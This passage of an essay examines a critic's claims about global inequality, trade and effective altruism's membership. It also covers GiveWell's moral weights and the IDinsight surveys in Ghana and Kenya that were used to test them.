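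Survey results also depend on which question is asked. People's satisfaction with their standard of living depends a lot on their expectations, which may be very different for a Finn and a Bangladeshi. Expectations also affect answers about life as a whole to some degree, but those answers are more clearly related to income. Hillebrandt and Halstead report that no country with income above $20,000 per person has an average life satisfaction below 5 out of 10, and that almost no country below $3,000 has an average above 5. Countries between those incomes vary widely, and most of Wry's examples of satisfied poorer countries are in this group.

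Wry would rightly reply that satisfaction is only one measure, and that a fuller one should include leisure. Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built such a measure in 2016, combining consumption, leisure, inequality and length of life. Hillebrandt and Halstead report that it changes some comparisons a great deal. France has about 60% of America's income per person but 92% of its welfare, because the French work less, live longer and are more equal. Across all the countries, however, the measure correlates with income at 0.96. Some of this correlation is built in, since consumption is a large part of both. I find it more informative that most poor countries do worse on this measure than their incomes suggest, because of shorter lives and extreme inequality.

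This evidence doesn't prove that growth makes people happier. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin argued that countries don't become more satisfied as they grow richer, even though rich countries are more satisfied than poor ones at any given time. Economists still disagree about this. But Wry uses the scatter plot to make an argument about differences between countries, and that argument fails, though it is true that some poor countries are as content as some rich ones.

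### Labour and pollution in trade

The evidence better supports Wry's claim that rich countries consume a great deal of poor countries' labour. Economists estimate this with input-output tables, which record what each industry in each country buys from every other. If *A* is the table of inputs needed per unit of output, *y* is everything a country's residents finally consume, and *I* is the identity matrix, then the total production needed is (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*y*. Multiplying this by *l*, the hours of work per unit of output in each industry, gives the hours embodied in the country's consumption. The inverse accounts for inputs at every stage of production, so the hours for a shirt sold in Germany include those of the Bangladeshi who sewed it, the Indian who grew the cotton, and whoever made the fertiliser.

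Jason Hickel, Morena Hanbury Lemos and Felix Barbour (2024) used this method in *Unequal exchange of labour in the world economy*. They found that in 2021 rich countries received 826 billion more hours of embodied labour from the Global South than they sent back, which roughly doubled the labour available for their consumption. Southern wages were 87% to 95% lower than Northern wages for work of the same skill level.

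The usual reply is that wages differ because productivity does, and that an unequal exchange of hours can still benefit both sides. Suppose a worker in a rich country can make a machine part in one hour or a shirt in half an hour, while a worker in a poor country needs twenty hours for the part and two for the shirt. If they trade one part for five shirts, the poor worker spends ten hours making shirts and gets a part that would have taken twenty. The rich worker spends one hour making the part and gets shirts that would have taken two and a half. Both save time, even though the poor worker works ten times as long for the trade.

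Hickel and colleagues compare workers of equal skill, which answers part of this reply. But equally skilled people can produce very different amounts depending on their machines, roads and power supply, so a wage gap at equal skill doesn't by itself show that anyone is underpaid relative to what they produce. The exporters' history also counts against describing this trade as simply a drain. China sent enormous amounts of labour abroad in its goods, and according to the World Bank, the number of people there in extreme poverty fell from about a billion in 1990 to almost none by 2015, though exports were not the only cause.

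The example does not show that the *terms* were fair. At a price of eight shirts per part, both workers would still gain, but the rich one would gain much more. Wry asks whether the richest tenth would live as well in a more equal world. Estimates of embodied labour are a reason to take that question seriously, but they can't settle it. So the claim about labour flows holds, but the claim that Northern comfort comes from "siphoning" comfort from the South holds only in part.

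The claim that imports are the main reason for rich countries' cleaner air is weaker. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018) tested it for the United States in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* Emissions of the main air pollutants from American factories fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008, although the factories produced more. Factories mostly kept making the same kinds of goods with less pollution, whereas imports would have lowered emissions by replacing American production of dirty goods. Shapiro and Walker attribute most of the fall to environmental regulation.

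Consumption in rich countries nevertheless does damage abroad. Qiang Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Transboundary health impacts of transported global air pollution and international trade*, combined trade tables with models of how pollution moves through the air and affects health, and linked consumption in the United States and Western Europe to more than 108,000 early deaths in China in 2007. Wry is right that consumers in rich countries cause pollution elsewhere, but this is not, as Wry claims, the main reason their own air is clean.

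Wry relies on Dani Rodrik for the queue of countries. In *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), Rodrik studied how manufacturing's share of employment and output rises and then falls as a country gets richer. He found that in recent decades this share has peaked at a lower level, and at much lower incomes, than it did for the early industrialisers. Many countries are therefore losing factory jobs before they become rich, and Latin America has been hit especially hard.

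This partly supports Wry's claim that the old route to prosperity has narrowed, but it doesn't establish that a shortage of poorer countries is the cause. Rodrik dates the change to well before this century, and Asian countries and successful exporters of manufactures largely escaped it. He explains it by globalisation and labour-saving technology. If Rodrik is right, a country can get stuck even when poorer countries are available, because its own factories can't compete or no longer need many workers.

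### Wealth on every continent

Wry's last graph in the series comes from the *World Inequality Report 2022*, and he concludes from it that the distribution of wealth on every continent is "virtually identical", but the report's figures contradict this. In Europe the richest tenth owned 58% of household wealth, the middle 40% owned 38% and the poorest half owned 4%. In Latin America the figures were 77%, 22% and 1%. The difference in the middle group's share is substantial, particularly for people trying to buy a house or get through a bad year.

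Wry is right about the poorest half, who own very little everywhere, but wrong about the rest of the distribution. The *World Inequality Report 2026* shows much the same pattern worldwide, with the richest tenth owning about three-quarters of wealth and the poorest half owning 2%.

Even if the shares were identical, they could not support Wry's argument. Wry looks at the graph and asks what we have been developing all this time, but shares don't measure how much wealth there is to divide. Two countries can divide their wealth in the same proportions while one has ten times as much per person and fewer of its children die.

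## Whether the movement's membership skews its judgement

Wry asks which groups take part in EA, and which assumptions held by members with an elite North-Atlantic education are least typical of humanity. He gives no data on either question, but Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, regularly surveys EA's members.

### Who the members are

Jamie Elsey and David Moss's *EA Survey 2024* found that 34% of its 2,078 respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom and 32% elsewhere in Europe. Moss added that about 7%, or roughly 145 people, lived in low- and middle-income countries, which are home to more than four-fifths of humanity. Half of these respondents lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines.

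Wry is also right about education. Of the 1,652 respondents who named a university, almost 80% had attended one ranked in the world's top 200, and almost 30% had attended one in the top 25. Three-quarters of respondents identified as White and 10% as Asian, and about 69% were men.

Little had changed since 2022. The share of White respondents fell from 78% to 75%, while the share of men rose by two to three percentage points. The combined share of Americans and Britons had been falling for years, but the decline seems to have slowed or stopped. Such small changes are hard to interpret because about 40% fewer people answered the survey than in 2022, and nobody knows how closely the respondents resemble the whole movement.

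Members are also unusual within their own countries. A quarter are vegan, and only 4.5% place themselves right of centre. "North-Atlantic" therefore describes only part of what makes them unusual. Recruiting more people with the same outlook in Nairobi or Delhi would not change the rest.

Members' priorities hardly vary by country. Elsey and Moss compared how highly members rated long-term dangers, such as AI and nuclear war, with how highly they rated global poverty and mental health. Britons leaned towards the long term more than Americans did, but by only 0.18 points, while individuals within each country typically differed from the average by about a point. This is limited evidence that geography matters little, because the countries with enough respondents to compare are all rich, and everyone in the survey had already chosen to join the movement. The survey probably misses people in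 poorer countries who think EA has its priorities wrong.

### Judging arguments apart from the people who make them

An unrepresentative group can still be right, and making it more representative would not improve a calculation that was already correct. Anyone can check the case for bednets without knowing who made it, and a trial that finds nets save children's lives is no less sound because a Harvard graduate ran it.

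This is a good reply for arguments that somebody has already made, but it helps less with objections that nobody in the group has thought of, and with value judgements, which evidence alone can't settle. For example, a donor can't learn from a trial how many families' incomes they would have to double to do as much good as saving one child.

A fairer test would be to give the same evidence to a different group of people and see whether they set different priorities. If they do, the original group's conclusions depended on who was in it. The original group could then no longer claim that its priorities follow from the evidence alone, although this would not prove that the new group was right.

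### The case from Wellington

Four members of an EA group in Wellington, New Zealand, made a fuller case than Wry's in a submission to the 2022 criticism contest. They were fairly confident that the movement's narrow geography makes it worse at designing programmes outside longtermist work. They were less confident that its organisations lack good ways to find their own blind spots, and thought this probably had little effect.

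Their argument about design concerns effective treatments that few people take up. Someone from the community is more likely to know why people refuse and to have their neighbours' trust. The four cited New Zealand's COVID-19 vaccinations, which the government at first organised centrally. By October 2021 only 49% of Māori had received two doses, compared with 72% of everyone eligible. Officials had begun giving Māori health providers more money and control that August, and between early October and early December vaccinations among Māori rose by 55%, twice the national rate. Some of that difference reflects the lower starting point, and the extra money may have mattered as much as the local knowledge.

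Their example from EA is Suvita, a charity that sends Indian parents reminders about vaccinations and recruits well-connected local people to spread the word. One of its founders, Varsha Venugopal, grew up in India and thought this might have been an advantage. But an outsider could also have got the idea of using local "gossips" from an earlier randomised trial, published in 2018.

Their main case study was GiveWell. To compare charities that do different kinds of good, GiveWell uses moral weights, which are numbers for the relative value of outcomes. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1, and preventing a death counts as a multiple of that. For years GiveWell asked its staff for their weights and used the median. A survey it commissioned in 2019 suggested that poor people in Ghana and Kenya had quite different values. The four complained that GiveWell had not funded a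 better survey in the two and a half years since. They also objected that when it revised its weights in 2020, it gave 60% of the weight to the views of donors, who presumably had the same blind spots as the staff.

The complaint that the movement's membership skews its judgement is partly fair. GiveWell (2025) acknowledges that the roughly 70 large donors it asked were not very diverse in race, gender, income or country of origin. But it asked them only how the value of saving a life varies with age, not how saving a life compares with raising someone's income. The value placed on different ages still affects which charities do well, since vitamin A supplements mainly help young children and deworming mainly helps older ones.

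The four wanted GiveWell to publish a timetable for learning more about recipients' preferences, to list its earlier neglect of those preferences among its mistakes, and to reconsider applying one set of weights everywhere. They also wanted it to study whether to score charities on how much they share power with the people they serve. GiveWell could start on most of these changes straight away. The four also asked funders to back more founders and grant-makers from places with the problems EA wants to solve, and asked local groups to discuss colonialism and paternalism.

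They also compared GiveWell's position to that of colonial governments and missionaries who claimed to know what was good for other people. The comparison is less useful as evidence of skewed judgement, because they used it mainly to argue that EA was damaging its reputation, and an organisation can have a poor reputation and sound judgement.

One left-leaning contest panelist wrote that the submission should have won at least $5,000. The panelist believed it pointed towards a mostly non-white, non-Western EA and considered this possible and desirable, though the four had not gone that far.

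### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

In the 2019 survey, the research organisation IDinsight interviewed about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty. This is the closest anyone in EA has come to running the test. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes two main methods.

In one survey question, IDinsight asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and to say how much they would pay, in small instalments, for a vaccine or medicine that cut this to 15. For a child under five, the average answer was about $204. Two hundred such reductions would prevent one death on average, which implies a value of roughly $40,800 per death prevented. IDinsight divided that by $286, the estimated cost of doubling a very poor person's consumption for a year, to get a moral weight of about 143.

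In the other, people chose between programmes for their community. For example, one programme might save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while another saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. Varying the numbers showed how much cash it took to change people's minds.

| Value of preventing a death (doubling one person's consumption for a year = 1) | Under five | Five and over |
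|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey: paying for lower risk | 143 | 118 |
| Survey: choosing programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell, 2025 (malaria deaths) | 116 | 73 |

Respondents valued saving lives relative to raising incomes much more than GiveWell's staff did. They also valued young children's lives above older people's, whereas the staff had done the opposite. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences* averages the two methods and puts the value of a young child's life at 4.9 times the staff median. The Wellington submission at one point misreports this figure as the value of young children relative to older people. That ratio was only 1.2 or 1.9, depending on the method.

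The result fits Wry's complaint about overvaluing income, since GiveWell's staff gave income more weight than these respondents did. But the respondents' values favour the bednets and malaria medicine that GiveWell already recommended over handing out cash.

The exact numbers are not very reliable. About 38% of respondents chose to save more children over any amount of cash, up to $10 million, and the estimates depend heavily on how researchers treat these answers. The share was 52% in Ghana and 24% in Kenya. The resulting value of a life was about $201,000 in Ghana and $14,500 in Kenya, or moral weights of roughly 700 and 50. The Kenyan weight is almost the same as the staff's original weight for a young child, but both countries' estimates have margins of error several times their own size.

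Risk questions are also difficult. Only 34% of respondents correctly said that a risk of 1 in 100 is greater than 2 in 1,000. Up to half of the participants in some German experiments made similar mistakes, so poverty is not the only reason. In an early pilot, making the vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay. The value of a life is calculated as the payment divided by the reduction in risk, so the more effective vaccine implied a value one-fifteenth as large. GiveWell later said in a document on its moral weights that it didn't believe the results were a true, credible set of preferences.

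The refusals to trade lives for cash don't necessarily reflect confusion, however. Many people said that life is sacred and has no price, a moral view that plenty of philosophers share.

Even a perfect survey might not settle the weights. GiveWell points out that how far to defer to respondents depends partly on whether a good life consists in getting what one wants or in something a person could be wrong about. It also depends on who knows the relevant facts. A Kenyan farmer probably knows better than an American analyst what an extra $286 would change at home, but may know less about how well a vaccine works.

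### From weights to grants

GiveWell changed its weights after the survey, though it also credits other arguments for the change. The new weights had no major effect on how GiveWell divided money among charities in 2019, and GiveWell found that other plausible weights wouldn't have made much difference in the near term either. IDinsight calculates that adopting the survey's results in full would have substantially reordered the top charities. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* goes further and credits the respondents with pushing GiveWell to spend more on health.

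These accounts are easier to reconcile if changing the weights has a larger effect in one direction than in the other. GiveWell funds few programmes aimed mainly at raising incomes, so valuing lives even more highly would shift little money, while valuing income more highly could shift a lot. GiveWell calculates that if it doubled the value of income, an income programme that it now rates at 6 times as cost-effective as cash transfers would rise to 12 times. A life-saving programme rated at 10 would also rise to 12, because healthier children later earn more. Halving the weight on a life from 100 to 50 would also make the two programmes equally cost-effective, and the unreliable Kenyan estimate implies a weight of roughly 50.

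Changing the people therefore changed the values considerably, but not the grants. This is moderate evidence that the staff's values were skewed and weak evidence that the skew led them to fund the wrong charities. GiveWell also found that its weights sometimes changed substantially from year to year as staff joined and left, so the choice of people mattered even within one office.

GiveWell's current weight for people over five is 73, lower than the weight its staff chose before the survey. Both survey methods gave weights above 110, so GiveWell has not simply adopted the respondents' values.

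### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

GiveWell eventually paid for more research. Its *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025) describes a $299,083 grant, mostly for testing new survey methods. GiveWell estimated a 70% chance that it would fund a full follow-up survey, and a 15% chance that such a survey would change the weight on a young child's life by more than half. Multiplying these gives only about a 10% chance of a change that large.

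IDinsight ran the pilots in Kenya and India. Its *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that the Kenyan results were broadly similar to those of 2019, and that about a quarter of people again would not trade a child's life for any number of cash transfers. The new techniques, meant to get more realistic answers, did not make the answers more consistent. The similar results make it less likely that the 2019 refusals were a fluke, but the same question could produce the same bias twice.

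In July 2026 GiveWell signed contracts for $6 million to $20 million of field surveys over three years. GiveWell's *Survey Delivery Units* (2026) presents the surveys mainly as a way to check facts behind large grants, such as whether people are chlorinating their water, and does not announce a new survey of preferences. IDinsight understands that GiveWell is preparing to include preference questions in upcoming surveys.

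Defenders of EA can also point to where the money goes. According to *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* and other recent GiveWell updates, GiveWell directed $427 million to work in 32 countries in 2025, which it estimates will save 86,000 lives, and it expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026. These figures are strong evidence against the claim that the movement neglects poor people, but they don't show who chose the programmes. IDinsight suggests that GiveWell may be among the most democratic private foundations in the world. However, GiveWell pays for IDinsight's surveys, and the people surveyed influence one input to a model that others designed.

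The movement is organising more in poorer countries. *Effective altruism events* lists 2026 gatherings in New Delhi, Abuja and Ho Chi Minh City. Attendance at the Centre for Effective Altruism's main conferences rose by 28% in 2025, but the Centre's growth figures don't show how much came from the Global South. In some programmes, such as a pilot for university groups, the Centre prioritised a high density of talent over larger numbers. That may be a sensible way to find able people, but it could also preserve the educational profile that Wry worries about.

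Evidence that new members have changed the movement's priorities is hard to find. Kouadio Meniansou Noel Arthur, who has run development programmes in West Africa, wants perspectives from the Global South to influence which problems EA chooses as well as how it designs programmes. The preference surveys cover only part of this, since nobody asked the respondents in Ghana and Kenya to compare bednets with research on AI or pandemics. A funder could test the broader question cheaply by giving the same grant applications to panels in Abuja and Oxford and comparing their choices.
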